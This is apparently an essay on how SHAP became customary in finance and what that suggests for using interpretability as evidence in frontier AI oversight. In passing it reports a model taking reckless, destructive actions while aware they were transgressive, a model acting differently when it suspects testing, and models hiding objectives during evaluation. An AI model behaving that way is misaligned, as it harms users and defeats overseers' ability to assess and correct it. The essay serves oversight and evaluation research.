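# What SHAP's Adoption as a Compliance Tool Suggests for Using Interpretability as Evidence in Frontier AI Oversight

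## SHAP, three interpretability methods, and the claims overseers want supported

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Its results increasingly reach overseers, the people who make decisions about a model, such as bank supervisors, government testers, and review boards inside AI companies. An overseer receives a chart or score computed from a model's internals and must decide what it proves.

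In one such case, from November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), describes one of the card's measurements. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally took the situation for a test and let that shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. An overseer could read the 43% as a warning that the model behaves well partly because it expects to be watched, or as a fairly harmless by-product of a more capable model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of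 the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour, and without one the 43% is consistent with either reading.

Fraud and credit departments already use a simpler chart, made with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that divides one prediction of a model among its inputs, or features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Nine years later, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) described the Shapley values behind it as the de facto standard for feature attribution, which means scoring how much each input contributed to an output. The screen used in that study, modelled on professional risk tools, gave fraud analysts the model's score, a bar for each feature, and short written reasons derived from the bars. These explanations are post hoc, meaning that software computes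 them after training, for a model that nobody built to be understandable. SHAP became routine while researchers were still arguing about what the bars show, which is why its history is relevant to the newer methods.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

The rule underneath SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1951 as a way of sharing out a joint gain. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. To pay employee *i* fairly, look at every group of colleagues that *i* could join, note how much the profit rises when *i* joins, and take a weighted average of those rises:

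$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*D* is the full set of players, and |*D*| is the number of players. *S* is any group that leaves out player *i*, including the empty group. The value function *v* gives the payoff that a group earns on its own, so the term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. The fraction weights that contribution by the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* when the players arrive one at a time in random order. The result, φ*ᵢ*, is the Shapley value of player *i*.

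For a model, the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. An invented lending model with two features, income and repayment history, gives one applicant a score of 90. The score would be 40 with neither feature known, 60 with income alone and 50 with history alone. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after history, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. History adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 50 points between 40 and 90, and the chart shows income as the larger bar.

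The lending model would ordinarily produce only one of those four scores. A company can still make some profit when an employee stays at home, but a model that expects two inputs will not run on one. Chen and colleagues make this point in a section heading, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". Somebody first has to turn the model into a game by writing a value function that specifies what replaces an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee used the model's average output given the features that are present, often approximated by assuming that the features are independent. Other versions put in a fixed reference value or draw replacements from the data in some other way.

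The chart's meaning depends on this choice. Suppose a different rule for absent features gives a score of 70 for history alone and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Income then adds 20 and history adds 30, whichever is added first. History now has the larger bar, even though the model, the applicant and the score of 90 are the same.

Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness theorem that explains much of SHAP's appeal. Among explanations that add up feature by feature, only one has all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the model's output; a feature missing from the input gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The theorem, however, takes as given a mapping from "present or absent" to actual inputs, so it determines how to divide *v* but not which *v*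 to use. The claim that SHAP values are mathematically unique is therefore true, but it doesn't answer an overseer's question about absent features.

### Three methods that look inside the model

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes SHAP with the methods that identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs. That may be enough for a loan decision. But the worries about frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available) are often about something other than an input, such as an objective the model pursues without revealing it. Three methods now supply evidence on such questions by reading a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text.

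A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in the activations from one place in the model and returns a short list of active "features" from a very large dictionary. These features are recurring internal patterns, unlike features in SHAP, which are inputs such as income. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, and the dictionary is meant to separate them. A second network learns the dictionary from examples of the model's activations. Because the learned features have no names, a person or another AI model looks at the passages on which a feature is active and writes a label for it. An overseer therefore usually sees a label and a number for how strongly the feature is active.

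Circuit tracing produces a graph of the steps between a single prompt and the model's output, so a different prompt needs a new graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the graph from a replacement model, in which a more readable component stands in for part of the original. The nodes include internal features and words of the prompt, and the arrows are the effects of one node on another. Because the full graph can have millions of arrows, an algorithm prunes the weaker ones. In one example, a model has to complete the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the letter N. In the simplified graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to the answer "DAG".

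A probe is a small classifier. To build one, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The trained probe then uses the activations from a new piece of text to produce a single score. Unlike an SAE, a probe requires the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for and find examples of it. In return, the researcher gets a direct answer to a specific question, or at least to the version of it that the examples represent.

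### What the output is for

How much error anyone can tolerate in these outputs depends on what happens next.

Researchers often use these methods to generate hypotheses. They see an unexpected feature, guess at a cause, and test the guess with a different experiment, so a bad lead wastes only an afternoon. Investigations of misbehaviour begin this way, and they have become a large part of the work at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift there towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits that models directed at real people and systems.

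Monitoring, by contrast, means running a method over a model's activity in training or in service and raising an alarm when the output crosses a threshold. A monitor's usefulness depends on what share of real problems it catches and how many false alarms reviewers can get through in a day. A monitor that misses a third of the problems may still be worth running if other safeguards stand behind it. In arguing for monitors that read activations, Lindsey says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out, so monitors that read only text are likely to catch less.

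The third use is as evidence for a decision, where an overseer relies on the output to approve, restrict or refuse a model. There may be no later experiment to expose a mistake. The overseer usually did not produce the output and may be unable to reproduce it, and the developer who did produce it generally wants the model approved.

Nothing in an output shows which of these uses it is fit for, and an output produced for one use can easily be put to another. A graph that an engineer drew to decide what to test next can appear in a system card a month later. Lindsey lists understandable public communication about the causes of misalignment alongside the forensic work itself, which is reasonable because the public has an interest in knowing. But such communication also puts material that began as a lead in front of people who will treat it as a finding.

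### Presence and absence

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. The claim about awareness is a presence claim, meaning a claim that the model has a certain property. One well-examined instance can strongly support such a claim, but the analyst still has to show that the internal pattern is awareness of transgression rather than, for example, a response to dramatic wording.

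Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the opposite kind of claim, that a model lacks a property. This absence claim is that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where the misalignment in question is bad aims that would show up across situations and that the developer has not found. The company supports the claim with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose. Interpretability bears on the fourth argument, the alignment assessment, since the Mythos 5 system card reports its interpretability analyses as part of that assessment. The absence claim therefore does not depend entirely on any one method.

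It is much harder to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous property than a claim that it has one. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why this is true of behavioural tests. If a model does something dangerous in a test, we know it can, but if it does nothing dangerous, the record looks the same whether it has no hidden objective or conceals one during testing. They conclude that claims about the absence of deception or hidden objectives need evidence from inside the model. They add that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself, which matters because readers can easily mistake necessary evidence for sufficient evidence.

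An overseer who examines the model's internals faces the same ambiguity. A deception probe may detect nothing because there is no deception, or because it was trained on examples of a different kind of deception. An SAE cannot reveal a concept that is missing from its dictionary. The Mythos 5.2 scale is worded with some care on this point. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", but the state can still be present in the model.

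The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool finds the property when it is present. Say an overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool detects half of all hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 5%. If it detects 99 in 100, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so the detection rate has to be estimated separately. This is done chiefly through known-answer tests, in which researchers plant a property in a model and check whether the method finds it. Applying the results also requires an argument that planted properties resemble the ones that arise by accident. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms largely unsolved, even for models whose weights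 are public, so secrecy is only part of the obstacle.

### Validity belongs to the claim

Researchers in educational testing had a similar argument decades ago. A mathematics test may be good for placing pupils in next year's course but poor for choosing whom to hire, so it makes little sense to ask whether the test itself is valid. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and of the actions they base on that meaning. Critics object that this conflates what a score means with whether using it is wise. For interpretability, a narrower definition is enough: validity is the degree to which a method's output supports the particular claim someone uses it to support.

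On this definition, the same method can be valid for debugging and invalid for certification. Suppose an SAE feature labelled "deception" is active on a batch of odd answers, and an engineer who investigates those answers finds a fault in the training data. If that happens often enough, the feature is a valid guide to where to look. Now suppose a developer cites the same feature's inactivity as proof that the model does not deceive. This is a different claim, and the engineer's successes provide almost no evidence for it.

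*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such claims, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An ordinary probe supports this kind of claim, as does an SAE label, which predicts when a feature will be active but doesn't establish what the feature does. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. Knocking out a circuit and watching behaviour change supports this second kind of claim, but it doesn't show that the circuit is *the* refusal mechanism or that it would hold up against a new jailbreak. A claim about what would have made the model refuse one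 particular prompt that got through requires still stronger evidence.

They argue that researchers often describe weaker kinds of evidence in language suited to stronger kinds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends stating with each finding whether it is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. An overseer could ask for this now, since it requires no new science.

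Readers probably wouldn't notice a mismatch on their own, judging by an experiment in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026). A language model acting as auditor wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Among other variants, it received either a package of SAE labels and other internal measurements taken from a second model for that passage, or a package in the same format for a different passage. It cited about as many items from the wrong package as from the right one, 9.65 per report against 10.13. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports based on wrong packages at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 contained any warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor was a small model and could get the answers right by reading the passage, so the experiment doesn't measure how a careful human overseer would do. It does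 show that a report can look sound and cite plenty of internal evidence even when that evidence contributed nothing to its answers.

### What the comparison with SHAP would have to show

SHAP has little in common mathematically with SAEs, circuit tracing and probes, so if it is a precedent for them, it is because of how it came to count as evidence. Four mechanisms may explain how that happened. First, a convenient method spreads through practice before anyone has tested it for the use in question. Second, the tests come late, or come and change little (validation lag). Third, explanations start to satisfy a requirement by being present, whether or not they are correct or alter any decision (checkbox explanation). Fourth, software, skills and templates grow up around the method until replacing it is harder than putting up with it (tool lock-in). The comparison holds to the extent that these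 mechanisms applied to SHAP and the conditions for them also exist in frontier AI, where rules have begun to call for evidence about hidden properties of models.

The comparison between SHAP and frontier interpretability may well fail. SHAP became a standard mostly by custom and rarely by law, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a regulator writes a method into a rule. Interpretability researchers are also unusually open about what their methods cannot yet do, and they abandon tools quickly. Lindsey describes a team that substantially changed its priorities within a year, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in, at least among the people who build the tools. Other differences suggest that the problems could be worse for frontier AI than they were for SHAP. A bank's own validation staff can rerun SHAP on the bank's model, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that independent verifiers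 of frontier models generally lack the weights and activations they would need to run a probe.

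## How SHAP entered compliance practice, and how far it became a standard

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, long before SHAP existed, to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Traditional scorecards made this easy because they add up points for each answer on the application form, so lenders could cite the answers that lost the applicant the most points. A model made of several hundred decision trees often predicts defaults better, but it doesn't assign points to each answer. SHAP provides a similar breakdown by giving each input a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline.

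### From a paper to a line of code

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper included an estimator that works on any model. It draws groups of features, fills in the features missing from each group using a sample of background records, runs the model on every combination of group and record, and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. This is slow, because with 2,000 groups and 100 background records, explaining the output for a single applicant takes 200,000 runs of the model. The estimate also changes slightly each time the software draws new groups. Using every possible group would be even slower, since 30 features form more than a billion groups.

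In 2018 Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee published a much faster method for models made of decision trees. A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of splits (is income below £30,000?) to an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. When income is unknown, the method follows both branches of the split and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. If 30% went left, the left branch counts for 0.3. A Shapley value needs this calculation for every group of known features. But only the features on the path to a given leaf affect whether an applicant reaches it, so most groups are interchangeable there, and the method can send them all down the tree together while keeping count of them by size. For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each, a maximum depth of *D* splits, and *M* features, the work for one prediction falls from the order of the first expression to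 the order of the second:

$$T\,L\,2^{M}\;\longrightarrow\;T\,L\,D^{2}$$

With 30 features and trees six splits deep, one factor in the computation falls from about a billion to 36. Developers built the method into XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for tree models, so a data scientist could get SHAP values by adding one argument to the prediction call. The method weights a tree's branches by training examples, which is a choice about what replaces an absent feature, and a lender's staff could produce SHAP values for years without knowing they had made that choice.

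SHAP values can also serve more than one reader. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves overall. A refused customer wants a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones. One applicant's SHAP values give that customer a local explanation, and averaging the size of each feature's values over all applicants gives the validator a ranking of features. The same computation can therefore supply both the customer's refusal letter and the validator's file.

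### What firms reported in 2024

Firms' year-by-year adoption of SHAP is poorly documented, but the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides a good measure of its use among some firms by 2024. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority and published it that November. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks, and 75% of respondents were already using AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some explainability method. The most common was feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. If these are all percentages of the firms using AI, about 57 firms were using SHAP, or roughly four in five of those that used any explainability method.

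The survey's figures on model types may help explain why. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than three times the share of the next most common type of model. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and SHAP takes little compute to run on tree-based models. Random forests and single decision trees, which are also tree-based, were among the next most common types. The Bank did not publish a breakdown of explainability methods by type of model, so the survey does not show how often firms used SHAP on these models.

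The 64% figure does not measure how much firms rely on SHAP, because a firm that ran it once on a marketing model counts the same as one that runs it on every loan. Firms rated only 16% of their uses of AI as highly material to the business, and the published figures do not separate SHAP used for debugging from SHAP used in a validation report or a customer's letter. More than half of firms used at least three explainability methods, so SHAP was often one of several methods in use. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46% described their understanding of the technology as partial and 34% described it as complete. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from third parties. Explainability tools can therefore be in wide use across an industry in which many firms only partly understand the AI they run.

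These figures are also for 2024. A fourth survey appeared in October 2026, with a headline AI adoption figure of 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

### What the supervisors' bodies wrote

When researchers call SHAP a de facto standard, they mean that most people use it, which is clearly true at least among these firms. Supervisors use "standard" to mean something a firm has to meet, and whether SHAP is a standard in that sense depends on the wording of official documents.

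The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from more than 200 jurisdictions, comes closest to endorsing SHAP in its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). The IAIS says supervisors "should require that insurers are able to meaningfully explain the outcomes" of their AI systems, but it only suggests methods for doing so. Permission to deploy a complex system "could be conditional on" the insurer also using a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, an older technique that fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case in question. Among other options, an insurer could instead deploy only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. The IAIS adds that "even these state-of-the-art tools still have relevant limitations", which insurers need to consider and document.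 It also notes that application papers "do not include new requirements".

So an insurer could follow the paper fully without ever computing a Shapley value. But a compliance officer in a hurry is likely to turn to its table of examples, which lists SHAP values as the "Appropriate explainability approach" for underwriting. The table also gives a sample explanation for the customer, in which driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. A footnote repeats the warning about limitations.

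The specimen gives percentages of impact, but SHAP produces amounts, some of which push the premium up and some down. Suppose the baseline premium is £500, and for one customer driving history adds £80, vehicle type takes off £60, location adds £40 and everything else adds £20, making the premium £580. These amounts can be converted to the specimen's 40%, 30% and 20% by dropping the signs and dividing by the total of £200. If every sign were reversed, the premium would be £420 but the percentages would be the same. A customer paying £80 above the baseline and one paying £80 below it would therefore get the same sentence, and neither could tell from it whether their driving history had raised or lowered their premium. This is a flaw in the presentation and not in Shapley values, but it appears in a model answer for insurance supervisors around the world, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce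 the same sentence two months later as an example of what SHAP can tell consumers.

Their own paper is otherwise more reserved. It describes SHAP as one of three post hoc techniques, alongside LIME and counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. It then tabulates five limitations of explainability techniques:

| Limitation | What can go wrong |
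|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not faithfully represent how the model reached its decision |
| Instability and sensitivity | A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation may not hold for a wider population or dataset |
| Non-existence of ground truth | No universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete |
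| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation can look plausible |

The lack of ground truth makes the other limitations harder to deal with. An insurer that has to document the limitations of its tools can copy all five from the table, but without an accepted measure of correctness it will struggle to establish how inaccurate its own charts are. Researchers already knew about these limitations when the table appeared in September 2025, since the papers it cites in support date from 2018 to 2022.

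Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention a "lack of established or globally accepted explainability methods", especially for newer forms of AI, when discussing the obstacles firms face. This suggests that supervisors had not settled on SHAP. The Bank for International Settlements published the paper as the view of its four authors, so it does not commit anyone to a position.

### American rules on reasons and on models

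A requirement to use SHAP would most plausibly appear in American credit law, since that law has required reasons for individual decisions for half a century. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied that law to complex algorithms. An adverse action is a refusal or an unfavourable change of terms. Under the official interpretations of the relevant regulation, the reasons a creditor discloses "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

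Together, those two rules require a creditor to list factors but not to explain the mechanism, and SHAP's output is such a list. The list must also be accurate, which the form of the output does not guarantee. The circular names no method. It comments on post hoc explanations only in an endnote, which warns that they approximate the model and that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". The CFPB added that this may be impossible for less interpretable models, and that a creditor who cannot give accurate reasons is not allowed to use the model. A lender relying on SHAP would therefore have needed a way to show that its charts were accurate, and three years later Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no accepted measure of that accuracy.

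The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms. Both were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau's general reason was a new policy of not issuing guidance, and it did not dispute the content of any of the documents. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. But they no longer have a plain official statement that a post hoc explanation needs its own validation.

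Separate guidance covers banks' internal controls on their models. The previous version was issued in April 2011, six years before SHAP existed, so it could not have endorsed the method. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinds the agency's 2021 handbook on the subject. That handbook dealt with AI more directly than the 2011 guidance did. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, it told examiners to assess whether banks consider explainability when they rate a model's risk.

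The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, names no explainability method either. The closest passage concerns conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design and assumptions. The agencies write that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. A SHAP chart fits that phrase, as would many other things. The agencies define a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. A cautious bank could argue that its SHAP software meets this definition and validate it accordingly, but the guidance does not explicitly say so.

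The guidance also could not compel the bank, because it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the one American text that deals with model validation in general does not cover the systems most like frontier models. The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

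### Required, suggested or merely customary

The international insurance paper, the American credit circular and the American guidance on models do not require SHAP, though some national rulebook may. Only the insurance paper recommends it, and only for a particular job. American law required lenders to give accurate reasons, while supervisors elsewhere asked for explanations in more general terms. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, for instance, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats lack of explainability as one of the things that make a bank's model complex, and greater complexity can bring closer scrutiny. British banks therefore had good reason to show that their models were explainable, but they could choose how to do so.

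The timing also suggests that the supervisors did not cause the adoption. The Bank of England published its 64% figure more than seven months before the insurance supervisors' paper came out, so that paper cannot explain the adoption the survey measured. An earlier mention by another authority may have helped, and firms do talk to their supervisors without leaving a public record. But on the evidence here, firms chose SHAP almost entirely out of custom. Official bodies asked for explanations, firms found an inexpensive tool that produced roughly the kind of output requested, and most of the surveyed firms that used AI already had it by the time the international bodies named it.

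Firms can still feel strong pressure to follow custom. Once an international body has described SHAP as the appropriate approach for underwriting, an insurer that chooses another method may have to explain why, even though the paper's "could" leaves the choice open. That optional wording does little to relieve the pressure, because it comes from insurers' wish not to stand out.

SHAP's history shows that a method can become routine without a statute requiring it, provided that somebody demands an explanation and nobody in particular has to establish that the explanation is correct. The American agencies reasonably left the choice of method open. Had they named a technique in 2011, banks might have spent the next fifteen years using whichever one looked best before SHAP was invented. Leaving the test of accuracy open as well is harder to defend. American credit law did set an accuracy condition,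 and for three years the consumer bureau said explicitly that it applied to post hoc explanations, but the bureau's circular gave lenders no procedure for meeting it.

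## When SHAP was tested and what the tests found

By early 2020 there were several papers criticizing SHAP, but no agreed test that a lender could run to check whether its SHAP charts were accurate. The first of those papers appeared about two years after SHAP did. Most of the early criticism concerned what to put in place of an absent feature, a choice the software usually makes for the user.

### One model, two correct answers

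*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), a paper by three Amazon researchers, gives an example that can be checked by hand. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match in the data. The model returns x₁ and does not use x₂. An applicant with the values (1, 1) scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs.

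The answer depends on the score expected when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. One rule replaces x₁ with a value drawn from the whole dataset regardless of x₂, so the value is 0 half of the time. The other rule conditions on x₂, and since x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too.

| | Independent replacement | Conditioning on the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, neither input known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
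| Expected score, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the independent rule, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ never adds anything. Under the conditional rule, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, so half the credit goes to x₂, which the model never uses.

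Both answers satisfy the Shapley axioms, the conditions that distinguish the Shapley value from other ways of sharing a payoff. One axiom gives zero to any player who adds nothing to any group. This doesn't rule out the second answer because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the axiom applies to the game, not the model. In the conditional game, x₂ contributes because anyone who learns x₂ also learns x₁.

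The axioms therefore cannot determine which answer is valid for a given claim. A lender that must list the factors its model actually scored needs the answer 0.5 and 0. An investigator who suspects that a model uses postcode as a stand-in for race may prefer a method that passes credit between correlated inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

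Janzing and colleagues argued for independent replacement. A model's inputs cause its output, they said, so explaining an output means asking what would happen if somebody set one input by hand, and setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional rule and used independence only as an approximation. On Janzing and colleagues' view, independence should have been the definition. The general-purpose software already used the approximation, so it would have given 0.5 and 0 for the two-input model all along.

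### The critiques of 2019 and 2020

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had raised the same difficulty that August. They catalogued the ways researchers had turned models into games, and concluded that the results differ enough to make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". To see whether the problem arises in ordinary data, they trained a linear model on records from 442 patients to predict the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version of SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

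The arithmetic makes this worse. The most direct way to condition on an applicant's income is to average the model's output over past records with the same income. If nobody else has exactly that income, only the applicant's own record remains, and income gets all the credit when it is added first. The same goes for any other feature with a unique value. If every value is unique, all the features get equal shares, including those the model ignores. Counting close values as matches helps, but the SHAP values then depend on how close they have to be.

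Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the uniqueness theorem omits a necessary condition, that interchangeable features get equal credit. Without that condition, a method can have all three of the properties that Lundberg and Lee listed and still not produce Shapley values. One such method adds the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output. Adding the condition is easy and does not change SHAP values.

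They proposed their own method, Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features with values from a single reference case. It never assigns credit to an input the model doesn't use, and it is the only method that satisfies both this requirement and a few further axioms. The reference case still has to be chosen, and they admit that sometimes no choice is compelling.

In February 2020, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither rule is safe, and called the choice between them a catch-22. Their objection to the conditional rule concerns duplicate columns. In the invented lending model, income is worth 30 points and repayment history 20. If the lender's data holds repayment history twice, under two names, income is more likely to arrive after at least one copy of history, when it adds most, so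 its value rises to 33.3. The two copies of history get 8.3 each. The model gives every applicant the same score as before, but an unrelated factor worth 10 points, which used to rank below repayment history, now ranks above both copies of it.

Independent replacement avoids that problem but creates unrealistic applicants. For example, if a lender records loan size and monthly repayment separately, replacing one without regard to the other can produce an applicant who borrows £200,000 and repays £40 a month. The training data included no one like that, so the model's score for this applicant is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the SHAP values of real applicants. Other researchers have shown that a model's owner can manipulate post hoc explanations, including SHAP's.

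Another example from Kumar and colleagues uses only one feature. A model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. Someone with x = 1 gets the top score of 2. The average score is 0, so the SHAP value of x is +2. A person who sees that large positive value may well try to raise x further, which will lower their score.

### Methods that disagree, and an impossibility theorem

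Practitioners who doubt one explanation can compare it with another method's. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of the 25 said they almost always compared methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

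The disagreement also appeared when the researchers compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset contained criminal records with seven features. The researchers ran SHAP on all 128 possible groups of those features instead of a sample, so sampling cannot explain the disagreement on that dataset.

They then showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, about half of them academics, and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose the general-purpose version of SHAP 66.7% of the time and the least popular method 7.0% of the time. They commonly chose a method because it had better theory or a newer paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. One participant trusted a different method for its "paper and axioms", but the two-input example shows that these are poor grounds. The study's headline figure is that 86% of responses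 relied on arbitrary heuristics or offered no way to resolve a disagreement. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it represents only 12 of the 14 participants who said they met the problem in their own work.

Disagreement by itself doesn't show that SHAP is at fault, because the methods measure different things. A stronger result came in December 2022 from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. They asked what a SHAP value reveals about a model's behaviour near one applicant. Say a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score, and has only the SHAP value for income to go on. Let specificity be the chance that the user answers "raise" when that is true, and sensitivity the chance that the user answers "lower" when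 that is true, each for the least favourable model. For a broad class of models, and for any way of reading the SHAP value, they proved that

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the SHAP value and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The proof constructs models that share a SHAP value but behave in opposite ways. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. Changing the model only far from the applicant shifts the average, and therefore the SHAP value, but doesn't change the answer to the user's question. With the right changes, a model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can have identical SHAP values.

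This is a worst case, and real models may be less extreme. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler local methods did better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably. The safest method was to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, when checking whether a model responds to any of ten features, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too steeply.

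The theorem applies less directly to credit than its title suggests. It covers models that can produce sloping lines, as neural networks do, but the tree-based models common in finance produce flat steps. American lenders also only have to list the factors behind a refusal in their letters, not promise what would happen if the applicant changed one. The result matters most when a lender also uses SHAP to tell customers how to improve their score.

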